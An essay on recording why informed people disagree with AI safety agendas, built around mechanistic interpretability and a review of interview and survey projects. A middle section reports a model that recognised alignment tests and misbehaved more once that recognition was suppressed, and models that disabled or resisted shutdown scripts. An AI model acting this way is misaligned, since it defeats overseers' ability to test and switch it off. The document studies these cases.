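# Recording Why Informed People Disagree with AI Safety Research Agendas

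## Research agendas, objections and cruxes

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Much of it concerns the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Developers build a modern system by training a neural network on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the network can pass every test and still have learned something other than what they wanted.

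AI safety researchers organise their work into research agendas. Each agenda states the problem it attacks, its method, and its theory of impact, which is the chain of steps by which its results are supposed to make AI safer (many authors call this a "theory of change"). Many well-informed people reject particular agendas, and some reject the case for having any. Several projects have tried to record such disagreements in a form that other people can check, but many of them covered AI risk in general and few covered a particular agenda.

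### What a research agenda claims

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a network's internal computations, is a good example because its supporters and critics have both argued at length in public.

Developers mostly judge a model from outside, by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that this may miss a model that deceives its users or deliberately underperforms on a test. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the model's internals instead. They break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test them. Even the first step is hard, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. One popular tool for this step is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations (the numbers passing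 through it at a given moment) as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept that a person can recognise.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known statement of the theory of impact in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He described a "brain scan" for models, in which developers scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, use training to correct what they find, and scan again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This would improve safety only if signs of trouble are legible inside the network, the tools miss few of them, developers act on the findings, and all of this happens before dangerous systems arrive. Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model,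 but he thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more.

### Four kinds of objection

Someone who says "I disagree with this agenda" can mean that the risk is not real or is small, that the agenda addresses the wrong problem, that its method would not solve the problem, or that the effort is better spent elsewhere. Different evidence is relevant to each of these objections.

A sceptic can first dispute the risk by saying that nobody has caught an AI system scheming in ordinary use, so a brain scan has nothing to find. Amodei partly conceded the premise, writing that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking from truly real-world scenarios, only theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives a broader argument that AI will be safe by default, much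 as bridges are safe because engineers already work hard to stop them falling down.

The safe-by-default view often rests on doubt about instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and survival, because those means help with almost any goal. For example, a system built only to prove theorems would still have a reason to acquire computers and to stop people from switching it off. If the claim is false, a large part of the case for worrying about misaligned AI fails.

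People arguing about the size of the risk often cite their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Studies differ in what they count as a catastrophe and how much time they allow for it, so two figures are comparable only if the questions match. Some studies survey superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. People disagree about whether that skill carries over to questions about the next several decades.

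Documented misbehaviour would bear on the risk objection if someone had checked it for innocent explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, describes a case on each side. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed an internal direction associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The suppressed direction might also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team, which raises this confound, doubts that it explains the result. In the other case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had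 confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied. Another group, Palisade, still saw occasional resistance from some of OpenAI's Codex models after the same change to the prompt.

The risk objection is a disagreement about AI risk in general. It applies to every safety agenda, so it doesn't show what someone who holds it thinks of interpretability in particular.

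Other critics accept the danger but deny that reading a network's internals addresses it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) drew several such objections, although Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, was writing mainly about method. One commenter argued that the field had put too much effort into tractable work such as interpretability and testing, and that even wildly successful interpretability, without the rest of alignment, could plausibly leave a dangerously misaligned system. Another pointed out that a developer might need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, or safely deploy a model known to scheme, and that interpretability does not obviously help with either.

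The relevant evidence is whether anyone fixes the model, or changes a decision about it, after detecting a problem. Google DeepMind describes a project in which Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang removed internal directions for unwanted concepts during training, which prevented a model from picking up a broad tendency to misbehave. The project corrected the model as well as reading its internals, which counts against the strongest form of the objection. However, it took place in a research setting, and the researchers had chosen the problem in advance.

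In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) question whether the method can work at all. They argue that a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, but the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could have been far smaller. Any short explanation therefore omits rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a poor track record. In one DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months identifying the components behind a single task, and the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The compression argument is strong against attempts to explain a model completely, but much weaker against a tool that monitors for one behaviour.

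Nanda has a different worry about method. He thinks it is easier to find signs of deception than to show there are none, and it is unclear whether ruling deception out would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. He doesn't expect current approaches to produce a highly reliable safeguard for superintelligent systems, whether they look inside the model or only at its outputs, but he still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he had come to hope that interpretability would pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps.

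In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, suggests testing a written explanation of a model by replacing the model's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and checking whether performance holds up. He reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones, on which they have made progress. A well-known 2022 result needed more than two dozen attention heads, each of 64 channels, to account for one simple behaviour, and Gao's group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his group trained new models to be easy to read, and nobody has yet shown the same for an existing frontier model. A score above zero on the strictest tests for such a model would be evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott's view.

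Christopher Potts answers the complaint about interpretability's track record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by listing improvements that interpretability led to, including better image classifiers and language-model architectures. Most of these are performance gains, so they are less useful for judging whether a scan would catch a deceptive model.

Finally, a critic can accept all of this and still want the researchers to do something else. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then cut back. It argues that the technique did not justify the field's level of investment, though it does not call it useless. It bases this on comparisons with methods that need fewer resources. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In the Sonnet 4.5 case,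 the best tool was a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Comparisons of this kind, together with a count of who already works on what, are the right evidence for judging an objection about priorities, though the team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. One commenter replied that it is nearly impossible to state a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. A two-week trial against a baseline provides little evidence for or against this claim. *List of arguments against working on AI safety* also notes that "better spent elsewhere" reduces to one of the other objections unless the critic grants that AI safety matters to some extent.

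### Reasons and cruxes

Critics usually give several reasons for their view, and many of those reasons could be refuted without changing it. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger matter in dispute. The answer can change that view a little or a lot, and researchers have tried to measure how much. A person can also hold a view for many reasons, so that refuting any one of them would not be enough to make the person give it up.

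If someone opposes interpretability research because sparse autoencoders lose information, an interviewer can ask whether they would support it if the autoencoders lost nothing. If they say no, their crux is something other than the reason they gave. Pablo writes in an Effective Altruism Forum entry on cruxes that critics often raise objections like this and would still reject the view if the objections were fully answered.

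The DeepMind team is unusually careful to identify what its argument depends on. It opens with the Sonnet 4.5 case, but says in a footnote that the case is not a crux because the team's belief comes from the lessons of many projects. Refuting the Sonnet result would therefore barely change the team's view. The team also lists assumptions that do matter to the argument. Readers who are confident that advanced AI is very far off, or that it will look nothing like today's language models, have less reason to accept the argument.

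A crux can also emerge partway through an argument. In the thread under Nanda's post, one participant raised several doubts about what it would mean to understand 99.9% of a model, set them aside as pedantry, and wrote that "my actual concern is tractability". Someone who recorded only the initial doubts would have missed the participant's main concern.

A double crux is a question that is a crux for both people in a disagreement. Writing for the Center for Applied Rationality, Sabien describes a technique based on this idea in *Double Crux*.

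### What a reviewable record contains

Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is an early model for recording objections and replies. Turing set out nine objections to the idea that machines could think and answered them one at a time. Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and Turing replied that machines frequently took him by surprise. For some objections he quoted a named proponent, such as the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson in a 1949 lecture, and for others he named nobody. He wrote both sides himself and did not state what would have changed an objector's mind.

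A record that a stranger can review needs six things: the exact claim disputed, the reason, who disputes it, the date, what would change their mind, and any reply. The exact claim matters because "interpretability doesn't work" could be aimed at Anthropic's 2027 target or at Nanda's much weaker hope, and the same evidence could rule out one but not the other. It can be hard to identify who holds an objection. The review by Sharkey and colleagues, for example, has 29 authors and carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the views of any one of them. The date matters because people change their minds. Nanda used to hold the position that he argues against in his 2025 post.

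Writers often leave out what would change their minds. The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* is an early attempt to collect forum posts that include this. Its searchable table lists about 39 posts from April 2024 to April 2026, each tagged with its crux or what would change the view.

The DeepMind team's objection to ambitious reverse engineering is one of the few with an entry in every field. The term "proxy task" below means a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones.

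| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim disputed | Interpretability researchers should make near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks their main aim |
| Reason | Progress has been disappointing, and on several safety-relevant tasks simpler methods did as well or better |
| Who holds it | The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, whose members disagree about how much room to leave for curiosity-driven work |
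| Date | About 1 December 2025 |
| What would change their mind | An ambitious method, however complex, that verifiably works on important proxy tasks |
| Reply | Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, 5 December 2025: full understanding is more likely to stay useful as AI systems change, and researchers can already measure progress towards it |

Gao's reply does not meet the DeepMind team's condition above. Gao offers measures of how faithfully an explanation matches a model, but the DeepMind team wants results on tasks and had already argued that ambitious work should face the same test as everything else. Evidence on whether better scores on Gao's measures lead to better results on tasks, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model, might change minds on both sides. The disagreement may also be smaller than the two titles suggest. One commenter told Gao that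 full human understanding of an AI system was unattainable, but added that he liked most of the ambitious agendas, wanted them in the overall portfolio, and quite possibly did not disagree much about what to do.

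## Interviews and surveys that ask for reasons

The DeepMind team and Leo Gao wrote down their reasons without being asked. Most people who doubt a research agenda never write theirs down, so a record built only from published essays would over-represent people who like writing essays. Several projects have asked people directly. Some held long interviews and sorted the answers afterwards, while others sent out a list of statements and asked people how much they agreed with each.

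### From script to count: the Gates interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to the 2021 rounds of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Thirty-eight of the interviewees were PhD students and the median age was about 30, so the interviews mostly reflect the views of early-career researchers.

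For *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) cold-emailed researchers, paid those who agreed to take part, and interviewed each of them over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. Random selection makes the invitations fair, but it doesn't control who accepts. Researchers who think the whole subject is silly may decline an hour-long interview even if they would be paid.

In these semi-structured interviews, Gates worked from a list of questions but could skip some and follow up on others. After asking about the interviewee's own work and the benefits and risks of AI, Gates described systems that could do every job people now do, and asked whether and when they would arrive. Gates also put two arguments to the interviewees. The first was that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. The script illustrated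 this with an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers still struggle to turn such instructions into mathematics that a system can optimise. The second argument was a version of instrumental convergence that focused on a system's incentive to stop people from switching it off or limiting it.

One member of the team then read the transcripts of the 97 conversations and coded them, attaching short tags to passages so that the team could count remarks that made the same point.

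Interviewees split fairly evenly on the first argument, but the exact split depends on how their answers are coded. Of the 95 who responded to it, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 said at some point that it was not. At least 18 therefore said both, perhaps because they changed their minds or accepted only part of the argument. When the team compared groups of researchers, it counted anyone who had ever called the argument valid as accepting it, which gives 55 in favour and 40 others. Counting anyone who had ever called it invalid as rejecting it would have given 58 against and at most 37 in favour. Neither rule is wrong, but only the first supports a headline such as "most AI researchers accept the alignment argument".

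The most common reasons for rejecting the first argument were:

- People will solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which limits how much worse AI could be.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Developers will choose objectives that don't cause the problem.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

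People who rejected the second argument mostly said that developers would not design a training objective that created such incentives, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise closely enough to stop the behaviour. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about misuse of AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 thought that other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

The first reason on the list is the vaguest, and the team warns that its tag covered very different answers. The tag could apply both to a researcher who expects companies to fix faults when customers complain and to one who expects academics to solve alignment outright, though it would take different evidence to change each of their minds.

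These are reasons for doubting the risk, and they have little bearing on whether a particular research agenda would work. Gates did ask some people whether they would consider working on alignment themselves. Of the 55 people with an answer on record, 13 were potentially interested, though almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The others said that it wasn't their problem, that they would want to see examples in current systems first, or that they were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit. But Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration, so the people most likely to have reasons against alignment research were often not asked.

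The team admits that this kind of uneven questioning occurred throughout. It added some questions partway through the project, and Gates left others out when an interviewee seemed uninterested. The team also calls its tagging "somewhat haphazard". The taggers were not blinded, so their expectations of a speaker could have affected the tags they chose. Gates helped with the tagging and corrected some of it, but did not check all of it. The usual safeguard is for two people to code the same transcripts separately and compare the results.

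The team recorded each researcher's field twice, once from the interview and once from the researcher's website and Google Scholar profile, and the two often disagreed. Fewer than half of the deep learning researchers called the alignment argument valid when the team used the interview answers, but 65% of the 26 classified that way did when it used the online profiles. The team thinks the profiles are more accurate, but a reader who saw only one of the two charts would misjudge how solid the finding was.

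Eighty-three interviewees agreed to let the project publish anonymised transcripts, and the team invites others to tag them more systematically.

Gates's earlier release of 11 transcripts misled one reader. Five of the transcripts came from people chosen because their opinions about safety seemed especially worth hearing, and the reader concluded that many AI researchers know the arguments for AI risk well and hold nuanced views about them. Gates replied that this was true of the five but not of most interviewees, who had thought little about the world 50 years ahead and had not heard of AI alignment. The arguments in the wider sample were also less carefully worked out. The random sample is therefore needed to learn which objections are common, though the five selected interviews are probably a better source for the best ones.

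The counts are also old. Gates asked these questions before ChatGPT existed, and the script used GPT-3 as its example of AI progress.

### Smaller sets of interviews

Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 effective altruists (EAs) for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it devotes a lot of money and attention to AI risk. He accepted only people who thought that general AI could not plausibly lead to human extinction (leaving aside deliberate misuse), or who thought that the movement overrated AI safety. Half had spent a total of 10 to 50 hours on the subject, and 40% had spent 100 hours or more. Just over half did not work with AI at all.

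Many of their reasons were predictions about technology. Interviewees said that progress would be slow, that statistical learning lacks some unknown ingredient of intelligence, that computing power would hit physical limits, or that an AI system without a body could not do much damage. Others thought that people would notice a dangerous system and switch it off. Some of these reasons have aged badly. One interviewee doubted that a computer could ever answer a complex question such as when AGI will arrive, except by repeating an expert, and chatbots now attempt such answers routinely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.)

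Other interviewees objected to the research itself. One argued that small research institutes were unlikely to find anything important because they lacked access to the models that large companies were building, and that money should go towards influencing those companies instead. Another had worked in international development, where "nice-sounding ideas without empirical backing tend to fail", and had seen no clear theory of change for AI safety work. A third thought the movement was pushing more people into the field than there were jobs for. These objections are more useful for judging an agenda than the ones about physical limits, because a critic can hold them while accepting that the risk is real.

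Trötzmüller deliberately did not count how often each argument came up. A commenter asked which arguments were most common and which were the interviewees' cruxes, but the post lacked the information to answer either question. He had planned to report separately how many people doubted the risk and how many thought the movement overrated it, but gave up because most interviewees kept returning to whether the risk was real when they discussed whether AI safety was overrated. People evidently mix the four kinds of objection when they talk, even though the kinds are easy to separate on paper.

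Trötzmüller's invitation may also have shaped the sample. It asked for people who thought that concerns about advanced AI were "overblown", and another commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, pointed out that this could put off someone who was very worried about alignment but thought current approaches were hopeless. Trötzmüller replied that he had interviewed some people like that, that the sample was biased in many ways, and that he had wanted variety, not representativeness. That is a reasonable defence of a list of arguments, but it means the list can't be used to say what sceptical EAs typically think.

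In 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed five prominent people who were relatively optimistic that AI would turn out safe: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. They all expected AI to improve gradually, and several thought this would give people time to fix problems as they appeared. Gleave thought AI progress came from accumulating many small tricks and a lot of computing power. Hanson made a similar case from data on citations and past inventions, which suggest that most innovation comes in small pieces. Christiano added that many technical problems look intractable at first but are solved after ten years of effort.

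The interviewers were struck by how few of these reasons were technical. An economist or sociologist might be better able than a machine learning researcher to say whether engineers will stop and repair a faulty system or patch it and carry on, because that depends on institutions. Shah and Christiano both said that evidence on how institutions handle such problems could change their minds, and Shah said he would be pretty worried if AI improved in one sudden jump. A reviewable record needs to include what would change a person's mind, which Gates's tags don't capture.

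Shah's main reason for optimism was that people will probably fix problems as they come up, which is nearly the same as the most common objection in the Gates interviews. But Shah was a safety researcher who estimated about a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention, and he evidently thought the remaining 10% was worth working on. A table that counted only reasons would group him with people who thought the field was unnecessary.

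Euan McLean's interviews for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, come closest to recording disagreement about agendas. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), he interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them how AI might cause a catastrophe, what mistakes the safety movement had made, which research direction would reduce the risk most, what that direction's theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. He chose people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and also considered their seniority and how easily he could reach them.

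Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Evan Hubinger argued that it was the only robust way to find out whether a model is deceptive, because researchers can't yet tell how a change in training affects the chance of deception. Ajeya Cotra wanted more effort on black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour from outside. She thought they might deliver 85% of what the field needs, whereas interpretability might deliver 100% after breakthroughs that could come too late. Her objection is about priorities, and someone could test it by comparing how quickly the two kinds of work improve.

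Four of McLean's respondents complained that safety research had relied too much on theory, though they were mostly happier with recent work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that infra-Bayesianism, parts of singular learning theory and John Wentworth's research, all heavily theoretical, were unlikely to help, because earlier theory-only projects had not worked well. Hubinger replied that when researchers did much of that earlier work, they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. He agreed that the best work was now empirical. Much of this dispute is therefore about what researchers should have done in the past.

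Some respondents disputed the risk or the way other people described it. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI system seizes control, and two rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, pointed out that language models usually do what people mean, even when the request leaves out most details. He thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for one.

A handful objected to the project itself, because they thought people in AI safety spent too much time on theories of impact. When McLean asked Richard Ngo for his theory of impact, Ngo said he could make one up but mostly tried not to. In his view, scientific understanding helps in ways nobody can predict. This is similar to the objection about Newton and Darwin that a commenter made to the DeepMind team.

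The biggest gap in McLean's sample is the absence of anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organisation that has long argued that alignment is extremely hard. He approached several of its staff, but none was available. Nine respondents thought that the case for AI risk relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some also criticised MIRI's research or its secrecy, though Hubinger defended the research. Because nobody from MIRI was interviewed, a reader who counted the complaints could easily mistake them for a consensus.

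McLean also explains that "six respondents" means at least six people held a view and thought it important enough to mention, and that the other 11 may never have discussed it. So a count of six to two doesn't show that three-quarters of safety researchers backed interpretability. The counts also contain slips. McLean says that six people stressed spreading a safety mindset among AI developers, but refers to "those 7" in the next paragraph.

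### Surveys with fixed answers

A survey with fixed answers avoids some of these problems, because everyone answers the same questions and nobody has to interpret a transcript. However, the survey's designers have to choose the possible answers beforehand.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 of the Gates interview transcripts, then turned the top nine into statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, along with about 100 PhD students and about 20 of his LinkedIn connections. Of the 111 people who responded (about 10%), 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers. The safety researchers mostly came from a single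 fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey.

| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
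| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

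None of the statements is about a particular agenda. The closest is that safety work wastes time. People in industry disagreed with it most strongly, even though they were also the most likely to say that others overstate the risks. There were fewer than 20 of them, so the difference may be noise, but it's still a reason not to assume that everyone who doubts the risk also opposes the research.

Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool, think other people overstate the risks and expect that we can always switch a system off. Those in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect drives towards self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. He found the clusters by linking statements whose answers had a correlation of at least 0.25. This shows that certain beliefs tend to occur together, but not that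 the experts divide into two camps. 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, which belongs to the "tool" cluster, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, which belongs to the "agent" cluster. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both statements. They may think that the risk deserves attention but that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate.

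The survey's two best-known figures need to be read carefully. According to Field's abstract, 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper has 77%). A person can agree with this while thinking the risk is tiny, because "concerned" sets no threshold. The abstract also gives only 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

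Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

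This could be true, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. A correlation of −0.23 is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the 15% figure probably represents about four people. The causation could also easily run the other way, because people who find AI risk worrying have a reason to read about it, while those who find it far-fetched will stop before they learn the vocabulary. Adding even ten of the safety researchers to the pool strengthens the correlation without anyone having changed their mind, because they know the terms, are worried, and came from a fellowship that selects people for their interest in the subject. A correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

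Knowing a term is also different from having considered the idea. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew the term. Similarly, in the Gates interviews, researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument for it, and 30 people who had never heard of it called the argument valid.

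Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning. By the same reasoning, a critic could say that ignorance of machine learning causes people to worry about AI. Field explains the gap by saying that worried people are thinking about future systems rather than today's failures. That's plausible, but familiarity with safety concepts could likewise reflect what a person cares about.

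Field also ran a small experiment, which could provide better evidence. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts, then asked for their views again. Three texts warned about advanced technology or AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a short excerpt may not teach anybody much. The experiment therefore gives no support to the idea that scepticism goes away once people have read the arguments, but it is too limited to show that explanation fails to persuade.

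Question wording can matter as much as who answers. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries a single open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Its organisers concluded that existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with Field's 77%, because a researcher who names misinformation as the biggest worry could also agree, when asked, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Answers to an open question show what comes to mind first, which may leave out statements that people would accept if asked about them directly. Neither type of question shows what would change a researcher's view.

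People have also argued about whom to survey. AI Impacts, which surveys thousands of authors from AI conferences about the future of AI, added more conferences to one round after critics said the sample was too narrow. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. If people at those conferences worry more about present harms than about extinction, leaving them out makes the field look more worried about extinction than it is. The survey also misses their reasons, and inviting more people from the conferences already included would not recover them.

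People who work on AI risk disagree about what the danger is. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In one, a single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world. In another, many systems had accidentally learned to seek influence. In a third, systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people really wanted. The other two were war and deliberate misuse.

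The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but individuals differed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and nearly everyone gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The differences between respondents matter for research agendas because someone who mostly expects misuse has little reason to fund a search for deceptive goals inside a model, even if they have the same P(doom) as someone who mostly expects a takeover.

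The researchers had picked the five most prominent scenarios from earlier discussions, but the highest median, 20%, went to "other scenarios". Some respondents described what they had in mind, and nobody had publicly written up most of those scenarios. A survey without an "other" option would have missed this. But the survey didn't ask respondents why they found a scenario likely, so it shows where they disagreed but not which arguments they disagreed about.

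### Ratings of particular research directions

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has run one of the few surveys about research directions themselves. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

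These two questions match two of the objections to an agenda. A low importance score suggests that the agenda addresses the wrong problem, and a low tractability score suggests that the method won't make much progress, at least at that price. The table gives scores for some of the areas, with the number of raters for each in brackets. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows. Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal for using AI assistants to help people train stronger systems safely.

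| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
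| Mechanistic understanding of language-model reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two averages to get a "promise" score and rank the areas by it. Evaluation and monitoring ranked high, while traditional machine learning theory came near the bottom. But the ranking depends on very few people. Forecasting emergent abilities came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it the top mark. If one of them had answered "neutral", it would have fallen to sixth. The team calls the results directional and dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings.

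The answers on interpretability fit the public debate fairly well. Raters thought that a mechanistic understanding of how language models reason was extremely important, but were much less sure that $10 million would achieve a lot. The team lists this area among both its hard, long-term opportunities and its 15 most promising areas. It says that it filtered the second list for averages of at least 4 on both questions, but this area scored 3.5 for tractability. A funder could read the first list as advice to wait for a larger programme and the second as advice to pay for small projects now.

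A bigger problem is that the team recruited mainly by inviting authors of important papers in each area, and encouraged respondents to rate only the areas they had expertise in. This keeps out uninformed answers, but also most people who looked at an area, decided it was a dead end and went to work on something else. Somebody who thinks interpretability is a waste of time is unlikely to have written one of its key papers. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. The team reads this as a strong signal for funders, but researchers would hardly work in areas where they saw no promise.

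The written comments contain some real objections. One respondent worried that forecasting emergent abilities would also help developers make models more powerful, which could cancel out the safety benefit. On hidden capabilities, someone pointed out that researchers may find the abilities they already suspect and still miss the ones nobody has thought of. The survey form asked how to measure progress and what stood in the way of it, so objections like these came up only when respondents volunteered them. Asking anyone who gave a 1 or a 2 for their reason would have produced a much better record of disagreement.

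*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a more recent exercise, relied more on discussion than on a questionnaire. Its organisers asked more than 20 experts to identify the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities for AI security. They first interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop in which 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the options. Seven other experts judged how hard each option would be to carry out. People in a workshop can avoid some misunderstandings by asking each other what an option means before they score it, but they can also influence each other's scores. The final measure of importance is an average, so a priority that everyone rates as moderate can get the same score as one that some rate high and others low, even though a critic would learn much more from the second.

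### When the interviewer hopes to persuade

Several of these projects were partly meant to help people make the case for AI safety. Gates recommended the first transcripts to anyone interested in outreach to AI researchers, and *Interviews* includes a walkthrough that pairs common responses with possible counterarguments. Trötzmüller began his post by saying that AI safety needed better communication, and told readers to consider what each objection implied about how to improve it. Field compares AI safety scepticism to the doubts about climate science that delayed policy, but also warns against undue alarmism.

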